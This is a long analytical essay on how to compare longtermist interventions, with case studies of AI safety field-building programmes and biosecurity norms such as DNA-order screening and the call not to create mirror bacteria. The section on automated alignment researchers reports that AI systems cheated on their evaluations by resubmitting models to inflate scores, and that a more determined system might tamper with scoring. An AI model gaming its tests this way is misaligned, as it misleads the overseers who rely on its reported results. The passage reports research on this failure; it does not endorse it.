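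The number of causal paths makes no difference to this. Suppose Beckstead's reader draws his telephone and sends copies to scholars in twenty cities, each of whom might build it. All twenty paths fail because nobody in 1500 understands electricity. Suppose instead that he leaves his money to one college, on condition that its fellows in 1850 spend it on whatever then seems most likely to improve communication. This plan has a single bottleneck, because it depends entirely on the college surviving and staying honest, but he doesn't need to know anything about telephones. An inventor who sketched telephones in 1870, a few years before Alexander Graham Bell patented one, was doing work as narrow as the reader's, but at a much better time.

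Ord's example of the physicist Leo Szilard is similar. In the 1930s, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that would make an atomic bomb possible, about ten years before the bomb was used. Fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first, he urged other physicists to keep their results secret. Some published anyway, and Germany began a nuclear programme. But he persuaded the American scientific establishment to withhold research, which according to Ord helped protect the secret of the plutonium bomb. Szilard's aim was very specific, and he could pursue it usefully because he knew what the danger was and roughly how it would arise.

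The historical record probably makes short lags between action and effect look better than they are. In Ord's clearest cases of individuals reducing the risk of nuclear war, they acted at the last moment. Vasili Arkhipov, for example, overruled a Soviet submarine commander's decision to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. Ord warns that these are simply the cases whose effects are visible. A teacher who made a future officer more cautious thirty years earlier may have mattered as much, but historians would not know about it.

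### Comparing risks with risk factors

Leverage is the expected change in long-run value for each extra unit of money or work. If V is again the value of a future without existential catastrophe, a project that uses c units of money or work to lower the probability of catastrophe by d has leverage dV/c. Two projects that lower the probability by the same amount with the same resources therefore have equal leverage, even if they work in very different ways.

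"Leverage" has another use in this literature. In the 2017 interview with Wiblin, Ord says that preventing extinction gives the present generation very high leverage because extinction is irrevocable. Nobody will be left to undo it, so only people who live beforehand can help. This is a reason to expect a large benefit from each unit of successful prevention, but it doesn't imply that a given project has high leverage in the sense of value per dollar, because the project may have no chance of working.

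Comparing projects of different kinds requires a common measure of the problems they address. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord proposes measuring a problem by how much total existential risk over the next century would fall if the problem were absent and everything else stayed the same. This measure applies both to existential risks, such as an asteroid impact, and to risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly.

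He puts the total at about one in six. He guesses that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut this by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, because countries could co-operate more and would build fewer weapons. His rough guess for climate change as a risk factor is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The asteroid risk is far smaller than any of these. Yet he notices that effective altruists tend to welcome someone who works on asteroids as a colleague, but feel that someone who works on relations between China and America is doing something else.

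In 2017 he had instead compared the existential risk in a century with a great-power war to the risk in a century without one, and guessed that the difference was a percentage point or more. If a war has a one-in-three chance of happening and would add 5 percentage points of existential risk, the 2017 measure gives 5 points and the 2020 measure gives 1.7. A funder estimating the value of preventing all such wars needs the 2020 figure.

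These amounts don't have to add up to the total. Suppose one kind of catastrophe can happen only if a war breaks out and a laboratory has made a certain weapon, and there is a 2 per cent chance of both. Preventing the war removes 2 percentage points of risk, and so does preventing the weapon, but preventing both still removes only 2 points. A funder who pays for both projects and adds up their benefits will count the same 2 points twice.

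With this measure, equal leverage and unequal breadth are easy to combine. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's potential, and a project to improve laboratory safety cuts that risk by a hundredth. A second project cuts by a twentieth a risk factor, such as hostility between great powers, that adds 2 points to the total. If cutting the factor by a twentieth removes a twentieth of what it adds, the results are

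10 × 1/100 = 0.1 points and 2 × 1/20 = 0.1 points

At the same cost, the projects have the same leverage. The laboratory project affects one danger, while reducing hostility affects several.

The two projects had equal leverage on the funder's original estimates, but their difference in breadth would matter if one of those estimates were wrong. Suppose hostility adds equally to five dangers, including the pandemic, and she learns that she had overestimated the risk from engineered pandemics by a factor of two. The laboratory project loses half its value and is now worth 0.05 points. The hostility project loses only a tenth and is still worth 0.09, because only a fifth of its value came from reducing the pandemic risk.

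Ord calls risk factors a "dangerous observation". Almost anything people already value, including better education, might reduce existential risk a little. He worries that people who care about the long-term future will use this to justify continuing ordinary good works, which have plenty of support, and neglect the specific risks where they could do more. Even when a risk factor is very large, a donor may do little good by working on it if so many other things affect it that her contribution is tiny.

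### The argument from neglect

According to the EA Forum entry, Ord points out in *The Precipice* that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He concludes that even people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two should favour targeted work at present.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. People usually fund the best opportunities first, so the next dollar does less good in a crowded field. Suppose the value of spending x dollars in a field is a × ln x, where a reflects how important and solvable the field's problems are. The next dollar is then worth a/x. If broad and targeted work have the same a, and broad work gets 20,000 times as much money, the next dollar does 20,000 times as much good in targeted work. To prefer broad work, a donor would have to think that a is more than 20,000 times larger for broad work, which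 few people believe.

This advantage depends heavily on how fast returns are assumed to fall, though. If the value of the next dollar falls only with the square root of spending, the advantage of targeted work drops from a factor of 20,000 to about 140. If it falls with the tenth root, the factor is less than 3. A donor who thought broad work was otherwise a thousand times better would choose targeted work if the factor were 20,000, but broad work in the other two cases.

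We have good reason to expect governments to neglect extinction risk to some degree. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord notes that the United States has less than 5 per cent of the world's population, so even a government that looked after all its own citizens would count only about a twentieth of the harm to people now alive. It would also ignore nearly all the harm to future generations. Schools and hospitals benefit voters within a few years, which gives governments a reason to pay for them. This supports the claim that work whose only large benefit is a lower risk of extinction gets too little money. We can infer less from it about broad work whose benefits also go mainly to foreigners or later generations.

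The ratio of funding also depends on where one draws the line between the categories. If the world spends $5 trillion a year on education and similar broad goods, and $250 million on narrow projects against existential risk, the ratio is 20,000. But the list of examples attributed to Beckstead counts cuts in carbon emissions as highly targeted. If the world spends $500 billion a year on those, including them reduces the ratio to about 10. If carbon cuts are left out, but "broad" includes only work done for the sake of the far future, and that work receives $500 million, the ratio is 2. These sums are invented, but real ones would present the same problem.

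How a project is categorized doesn't affect what the next dollar would do for it. An asteroid survey doesn't become more crowded when an analyst puts solar panels in the same category. Education as a whole may be crowded while hardly anyone works on political representation for future generations, which Todd suggests as the basis of a new movement. A donor therefore needs to know how much money already goes to close substitutes for a project, and whether someone else would pay for it anyway.

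She also needs an estimate of how solvable the problem is. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for an exercise in finding faults in influential texts, criticizes Ord for estimating the size of each existential risk at length but hardly discussing how easy it would be to reduce. He relies instead on a "principle of proportionality", under which, if all risks are equally solvable or nobody knows which are more solvable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their size. The critics found no proof of this principle, only a conjecture in its original source.

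The principle does follow from the logarithmic formula. Total value is greatest when an extra dollar is worth the same everywhere, so a/x must be equal for all risks, and spending must be proportional to a. If the risks are equally solvable, a is proportional to their size. But the critics doubt that the risks are equally solvable. They think engineers and regulators already know a good deal about how to reduce biological risks, whereas nobody can say precisely how a disaster from misaligned AI would unfold. If they are right, a donor's dollar might still do more good against a smaller or better-funded risk.

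### Leverage as a result

Some definitions make leverage part of the difference between broad and targeted work. Beckstead's 2017 restatement, for example, calls targeted changes "very important". The claim that targeted work has large effects when the right scenario occurs is then partly true by definition, so a donor would learn little from it.

Leverage is better treated as a result to estimate after describing the intervention. The laboratory project and the hostility project have equal leverage but unequal breadth, so neither property can be inferred from the other. Leverage can also change while the intervention stays the same. Suppose the laboratory project has a lag of four years and would remove 0.1 points of risk if it were ready in time. It removes 0.087 points on average if the median wait before the pandemic is 20 years, but only 0.025 if the median wait is 2 years. Learning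 that the pandemic is likely to come that much sooner would cut the project's leverage by more than two-thirds, even though its staff, plan and number of causal paths stay the same.

A donor can also change leverage. If a field has $10 million and the logarithmic formula holds, a gift of another $10 million halves the value of the next dollar. The donor would then have to revise the leverage entry in every project profile in that field, but not the descriptions of paths, scenarios and lags.

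## AI safety field-building

AI safety field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people who work on making advanced AI systems safe. Field-builders seldom study these systems themselves. They might run a course, pay beginners' living costs, find them mentors or introduce them to employers, and their impact depends on what those people go on to do. In Ord's terms this is growth, but all the extra work is meant to reduce one danger. The aim is therefore narrow, even though nobody can predict what any one graduate will contribute.

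### Three programmes

MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, describes itself as the largest in the field. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. Fellows spend twelve weeks on research under a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit. MATS promised each 2026 summer fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, and housing, meals and travel. In an appeal for donations, its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. He reported that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 per cent have founded organisations or teams in the field. He did not explain how he calculated either figure or compare alumni with people who had not taken part.

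MATS also surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and got 123 replies. When asked what the programme had done for them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the answers as an upper bound on its effect.

The Horizon Fellowship places people who understand technology in American policy jobs. It placed 27 fellows in 2025, its largest group so far, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) repeats the programme's claim that over 90 per cent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. Fellows already work full-time in such roles during the fellowship, so many of them may have stayed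 in similar work.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is much cheaper, with proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. It has also been evaluated by an outside firm, Arb Research, though the camp's organisers commissioned the work and the firm's directors are alumni of the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed past participants, traced the careers of 101 of them, and judged case by case which ones would have become safety researchers without the camp. They had no comparison group. Their best estimate was that the camp had turned 7.9 per cent of participants into researchers, and they expected future camps to convert 5 to 10 per cent. If the camp converted nobody who ignored the survey, the share falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

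### The cost of one more researcher

MATS's 80 per cent is the share of alumni who work in the field, whereas the camp's 7.9 per cent is the share who would not be researchers otherwise. If none of the MATS alumni in the field would be there without the programme, each would have cost $40,800 / 0.8 = $51,000. If only 8 per cent of fellows were in the field because of MATS, each of those would have cost $510,000. Both figures leave out the time that mentors give free, which may be the programme's scarcest resource.

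*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters 2026) audited 17 programmes, including these three. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. MATS, one of the more open programmes, ran a survey that 46 per cent of alumni answered, and 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect good selection.

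She adds that a placement enlarges the field only if the graduate would not have entered it without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on the second condition. If a fifth of fellows meet the first condition, and half of those take jobs that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate, the programme adds one worker for every ten fellows.

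As a remedy, she proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Most programmes already score their applicants, and public profiles would show who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Single cohorts are usually too small for a precise answer, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

Kidd replied that MATS exists mainly to get strong people into the field faster, not to make every career possible. He cited an older survey in which 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Such a gain matters more when less time is left. Starting six months early adds 2.5 per cent to a twenty-year career, but about 17 per cent to one with only three years in which to make a difference.

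A member of ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised another objection. In their experience, the best three of fifteen participants may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and a study of borderline applicants would miss those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepts that her design measures only the effect on people near the threshold. A funder could therefore use it to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to judge whether the whole programme is worthwhile.

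### Paths from a graduate to a lower risk

A single programme can work through several causal paths. In 2025, alumni of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

A graduate who does technical research might find a way to stop models from deceiving people, but this reduces the risk only if the method works on the most capable models and the companies that build them use it. A graduate in government might help write a rule on testing, which then needs political support, competent enforcement and companies that comply. One election is less likely to end this work in government because Horizon's fellows have worked for members of both main American parties. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices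 and six in Democratic ones.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described safety research and building its results into products as distinct roles inside AI companies. The companies fill the product roles largely from their own engineering staff, so a newcomer from a fellowship is more likely to do research. A colleague must then turn that research into part of a product, which makes a job at an AI company a less direct route than it may look.

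The remaining path is to train others. A researcher who supervises four beginners may do more good through them than through her own experiments, but the training helps only if it eventually leads to work on one of the other paths.

All these paths start with the programme choosing someone able, who must then learn something useful and find a job. The MATS interviews suggest that hiring is a bottleneck, since each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore mainly hire people who need little supervision. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If the field lacks mentors, another hundred beginners will add much less than the number of possible careers suggests.

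Nearly all of the paths also depend in the end on the same few AI companies changing what they do. Government is a partial exception, since a law can compel a company that advice would not persuade. A less visible link is that fellows tend to read the same papers and learn from the same mentors. If the field has misunderstood where the danger lies, the researcher and the Senate adviser may both be working on the wrong problem.

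### Speeding up the systems

A person who can make a language model more honest can usually make it more capable too. Graduates may leave safety work for ordinary AI development. Those who stay may make models easier to control, which could help companies sell them sooner and pay for the next ones. One participant in the discussion of the audit mentions serious disagreement among safety researchers over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has been good or bad for safety. If specialists cannot agree about a technique already in wide use, a programme's organisers can hardly be sure whether their graduates' future work will do good or harm.

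However, MATS's figures suggest that most of its alumni stay in the field. Some have founded organisations that might not exist otherwise, as Marius Hobbhahn says of Apollo Research, which he runs and which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Programmes can also select for motive, and MATS staff consider whether to do this more strictly in *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. An earlier MATS analysis had found that mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the applicants who scored in the top fifth for their theory of how their work would help, compared with 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The correlation was weak, about 0.14, and an applicant's stated theory may be a poor guide to the job they hold five years later.

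None of this measures the net effect. A count of alumni who "work on AI safety" can include both people who made a dangerous model safer and people who helped to release it a year early. Even a small share of the second group could cancel much of the benefit. If a helpful graduate does 1 unit of good and a harmful one does 4 units of harm, the programme does no net good once a fifth of its graduates are harmful (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). Following the rejected applicants would help answer part of this question by showing whether programmes change how many people go into ordinary AI development.

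### When advanced AI arrives

Kidd says that the median forecast puts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, only a few years away. He uses this to argue against a randomised trial, which might give scarce mentors slightly weaker fellows and would take 6 to 18 months to produce results. Other forecasters expect such systems decades from now, and a funder who agrees with them might choose a median date of 2050.

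The choice greatly changes the timing entry. According to Kidd, new organisations, senior appointments and important research typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship, so a lag of two years is reasonable for someone who works under supervision. Someone who can set a research agenda and train others needs longer, and the eight years used here is a guess. The figures below are the chances that each is ready in time, using the same lag formula as for the pandemic course and taking "a few years" to mean three.

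| | Median wait of 3 years | Median wait of 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised researcher (lag of 2 years) | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Research leader (lag of 8 years) | 0.16 | 0.79 |

If the short forecast is right, a funder should probably prefer people who are nearly ready, such as experienced engineers and civil servants who could change jobs this year. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. If the long forecast is right, she has time for slower methods, such as the residency of one or two years that Kidd hopes to start for senior researchers.

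Growth also matters more if the long forecast is right. If each researcher trained one other every four years, and the recruits did the same, one person would become 64 in 24 years but fewer than two in three years. The shortage of mentors would slow this growth well before the number reached 64. A distant date also strengthens Ord's case for leaving specialist training until later. With a later arrival, a fellow trained in 2026 is more likely to be ready, but it matters less that she was trained in 2026.

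### Automated alignment researchers

People might also finish their training in time but find that machines can do the work. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an early test of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen belongs to the Anthropic Fellows Program, one of the 17 programmes in the audit, so a field-building programme has helped produce evidence that the field may need fewer people for some tasks.

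They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, and gave them ten well-known faults to correct, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried each for about half an hour and built on whatever scored best. A second system rejected proposals that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the rules disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

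The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults, on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

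For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Five automated researchers at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the computers that trained the small models, compared with $1,200 for one person paid $150 an hour for eight hours.

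The contest was uneven because each person had one attempt and no chance to revise it, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Another of their tests is more relevant to field-building. They started 30 automated runs from the human ideas and 30 others with no assigned direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas therefore gave no noticeable advantage as starting points, though every run could draw on literature that people had written.

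All this depended on existing tests. People had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and without a test the automated researchers had nothing to work towards. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a system more determined to cheat could tamper with the scoring itself.

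Trained people may therefore soon stop being the bottleneck for faults that are easy to define and test. They probably remain the bottleneck for noticing new faults, judging whether a test measures the right thing, and persuading a government or company to act. The MATS interviews, done months earlier, fit this fairly well. Organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years, and said senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise bad code.

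Experienced people seem most likely to remain valuable, but they take longest to train. For a funder who expects advanced AI in three years, a programme for beginners may teach skills that machines already have, and a programme for leaders may finish too late. Recruiting people who gained their experience in other fields avoids both problems, provided they can quickly learn how the new field works.

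### The profile

The table compares field-building with a single technical project, such as developing a training method to reduce sycophancy, and with general science education. The lags are rough guesses.

| | AI safety field-building | Training method against sycophancy | General science education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway specificity | Many paths, with shared steps at both ends; loosely tied to any one result | One main path; closely tied to one fault | Very many paths to very many results |
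| Scenario dependence | High | Higher still, because this particular fault must also matter | Low |
| Timing | About two years for a supervised researcher, perhaps eight for a leader | Months, if companies adopt it | Decades |
| Leverage | Unknown; depends on how many people a programme adds and on how much harm they do | Cheap to produce, but with an unknown effect on existential risk | Unknown; the field is already very large |

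Field-building is targeted in the problem it addresses but broad in how it might help. A funder chooses it to reduce one danger, but no one can predict whether a given fellow will do so by writing code, drafting a rule or teaching someone else. It is partly targeted under Beckstead's 2013 definition, because it aims at a narrow class of effects, and partly broad, because the particular effects are hard to foresee. It is mostly targeted under the 2017 restatement, and indirect and broad in Cotton-Barratt's vocabulary.

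The sycophancy project differs from the fellowship mainly in the first entry. If the method fails or companies ignore it, little remains except what the researchers learnt, whereas a fellowship can survive the failure of any one graduate's project. Science education has much more of this advantage, and its value doesn't depend on advanced AI being dangerous, since a chemistry teacher's pupils will be useful in nearly any century. But it reduces the risk from AI only very diffusely, and it gives no reason to expect that the pupils who go into computing will make AI safer.

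A mistake about the scenario can reduce the value of every path in a field-building programme at once. Suppose a funder estimates a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives late enough for her graduates to be ready and that they are still needed to make it safe, and that their training is worthless otherwise. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the programme and every path within it have half the expected value she thought. She could reduce the loss by teaching skills that are useful elsewhere. Horizon prepares people for policy on emerging technology in general, and BlueDot Impact, which says it trained over 10,000 people in 2026, also teaches biosecurity. But the more of a programme's value comes from such uses, the less targeted it is by problem.

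## Biosecurity norms

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people back with approval, blame or law. Unlike field-building, which changes who works on a danger, a norm changes what people already in a field are willing to do. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse or accidental release of dangerous biological material, relies on several norms, some of which cover far more conduct than others.

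### Four norms

The most general biosecurity norm is the taboo on using disease as a weapon. Its main legal form is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The convention covers a wide range of threats. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must deal with threats to agriculture and equipment as well as threats involving AI.

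A somewhat narrower norm is that biologists should consider beforehand whether an experiment could make a disease more dangerous, and should not do some experiments at all. In January 2012, for example, leading influenza researchers agreed to pause some of their work on bird flu, and the pause lasted a year. The US government stopped funding similar work in 2014 and issued rules for reviewing it in 2017.

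Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. The norm on these orders applies mainly to the suppliers, which should screen each order before shipping it. They do this by checking what the customer wants and who the customer is.

The narrowest norm concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, though none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail against mirror bacteria. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, they thought nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that these would not be exceptionally dangerous. They also asked funders to refuse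 such projects, but thought research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine, could continue.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it was expanding a secret weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learnt how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

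The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect the Soviet laboratories, and it still has no binding verification system. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026), the treaty's 189 member states keep the rules in good faith and exchange voluntary annual declarations about their civilian work.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that the taboo can't stop a determined state, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Soviet leaders had to hide the weapons, and a government can't deter an enemy with weapons it denies having. But the secrecy made it harder for other countries to prepare.

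Cases of apparent success are just as hard to interpret. President Richard Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. So one can't credit the treaty whenever a member state has given up a programme. Some programmes may not have ended at all. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that US intelligence agencies have begun to state outright that offensive programmes are active today.

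### Restraint among scientists

Scientists have a better record of keeping to limits they set for themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. By most accounts everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

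Researchers could comply with the pause fairly easily because it lasted only months and they could expect to return to their work. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar gives little evidence about people who want to do harm.

Researchers who follow the mirror-life norm give up the goal of making mirror cells, perhaps for good. At a US National Science Foundation workshop in 2018, 80 or 90 specialists in synthetic cells discussed making them. In DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the biologist John Glass recalls that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea" and that several groups got money to begin. Several signatories of the 2024 warning once had the same goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories now believe nobody is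 actively pursuing it.

This is good evidence that some scientists changed their aims, since they gave up something they had wanted to do. It isn't yet evidence that the norm has prevented a mirror bacterium. The signatories thought in 2024 that the ability to make one was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had the means to break the norm. The signatories might also not know about a secret project. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, some researchers aren't convinced it is prudent to call for moratoriums before anyone has established that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it.

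### How a norm works

First, a norm can affect what scientists attempt. The signatories of the mirror-life warning changed their minds because of their own analysis, not because of a norm. A norm probably matters more for a student who will never read their 299-page technical report but knows that no supervisor would accept a mirror-life project.

DeMarco reports an estimate that making a mirror microbe would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, so large funders have a lot of influence over people who still want to try. International bodies have given these funders reasons to refuse. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026 that accepts work on mirror molecules but not on organisms that can reproduce. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee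 recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for attempts to make mirror organisms.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a binding rule adopted in July, prohibits federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is roughly research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. A footnote adds that this includes creating mirror organisms. The norm against creating them, the narrowest of the four, therefore now carries penalties as a small part of the broader norm of restraint in research.

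Journals can refuse to publish the results of forbidden experiments, which makes such work less useful to a scientist's career. A refusal can discourage future experiments, but it comes too late to prevent the one already done. The US policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review.

A norm limits what governments can defend in public. No state now claims a right to biological weapons, and states use the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse one another. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alleged that the United States and its allies were breaching it through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. He would have had little reason to make the accusation if nobody cared about breaches. But the convention has no inspectors, so it is hard to clear a country that has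 been falsely accused.

Norms also help people notice breaches, because they know what to look for. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the United States asked Moscow about a possible violation of the treaty, but couldn't check the answer. The 2026 research policy makes checking easier. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. A review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Anyone whose funded work may have become such research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

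### Norms and enforcement

Critics often object that a norm works only as well as it is enforced. The Soviet programme is the obvious example, and DNA screening is a current one. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the industry's voluntary scheme "largely an honor system", in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. Gammack works for a company that sells synthetic DNA and might benefit from rules that bind its cheaper rivals. But suppliers do have an incentive to skip the checks, and Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 most large suppliers screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

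A few careless suppliers can undo much of the benefit. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 per cent screen and that 90 per cent of those would catch a particular dangerous order. Then 72 per cent of suppliers would refuse it. A buyer who tries one supplier at random has a 0.28 chance of getting the order, and one who tries five has a chance of

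1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81

If 90 per cent of suppliers screened, the buyer's chance of success over five attempts would still be 0.65. But if the first refusal always led to a report, and the police then stopped the buyer, the chance would fall to 0.28 even with 80 per cent screening. So in this example, reporting refused orders helps more than recruiting another tenth of the suppliers, though it only helps if somebody acts on the reports.

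Defenders of norms reply that norms make enforcement possible. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) partly supports this claim. Some companies were already screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed a faster, cheaper but less thorough method. They withdrew it within months after criticism, although no law required them to. Later that year, both helped found a consortium with a common protocol. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in its 2024 framework. An executive order in May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace it.

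The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A government agency will test the screening systems, and suspicious orders must be reported to the authorities. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. When officials wrote these rules, they could build on a working practice and had the support of much of the industry.

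Epstein and colleagues say that companies began their efforts at least partly to make sure any regulation would be well reasoned, so the prospect of a law also helped to create the norm. Enforcement has been slow and incomplete. The new policy won't be fully in force until October 2027, and it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills before Congress would close this gap, and the European Union is considering fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue.

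The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a code of conduct and voluntary commitments could similarly "pave the way" for governments to act on mirror bacteria. The US funding ban followed within a year, though it is hard to know whether the commitments caused it. A norm doesn't always lead to enforcement. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has gone half a century without inspectors.

How much enforcement a norm needs depends on whom it has to restrain. A university scientist needs colleagues, grants and publications, so a norm can have a strong effect even if nobody has broken a law. The Soviet programme had its own money, staff and secrecy, so other scientists' disapproval could do little to restrain it. The objection is therefore strongest for the taboo on weapons and weakest, at least for now, for the norm against mirror bacteria. It will become stronger there if the cost of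 making mirror bacteria falls until a small private group can afford it.

### Narrow rules with wide protection

A norm may govern very little behaviour and still protect against many dangers.

| Norm | Conduct it governs | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo on biological weapons | Making, keeping or using disease as a weapon | Deliberate attacks with any disease or toxin |
| Restraint in risky research | Experiments that could make a disease agent more dangerous | Accidents and misuse involving many agents |
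| Screening of DNA orders | How suppliers check orders and customers | Misuse of many kinds of DNA by any buyer |
| Call not to create mirror bacteria | Making one kind of organism | Accidents and misuse involving that organism |

Screening differs most between the two columns. A supplier runs the same checks whether the buyer is a terrorist or a careless student, whatever the disease, and in 2056 as in 2026. The checks cover so much because many harmful plans would have to pass through the same step. Relying on one step makes a plan fragile, as with the education campaign that depended on one law, but here the fragile plans are the attackers', so the bottleneck helps defenders.

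Screening by suppliers can stop only plans that rely on those suppliers, and Epstein and colleagues cite biosecurity specialists who point out that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Suppliers must also update what they screen for, because most current systems, according to Gammack, look for similarities to known pathogens and toxins, and AI may produce dangerous designs that don't resemble them.

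A norm protects people only while it lasts. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Funders who want long-term protection may therefore need to keep paying for training, meetings and reviews even when nobody seems tempted to break the norm.

### Two profiles

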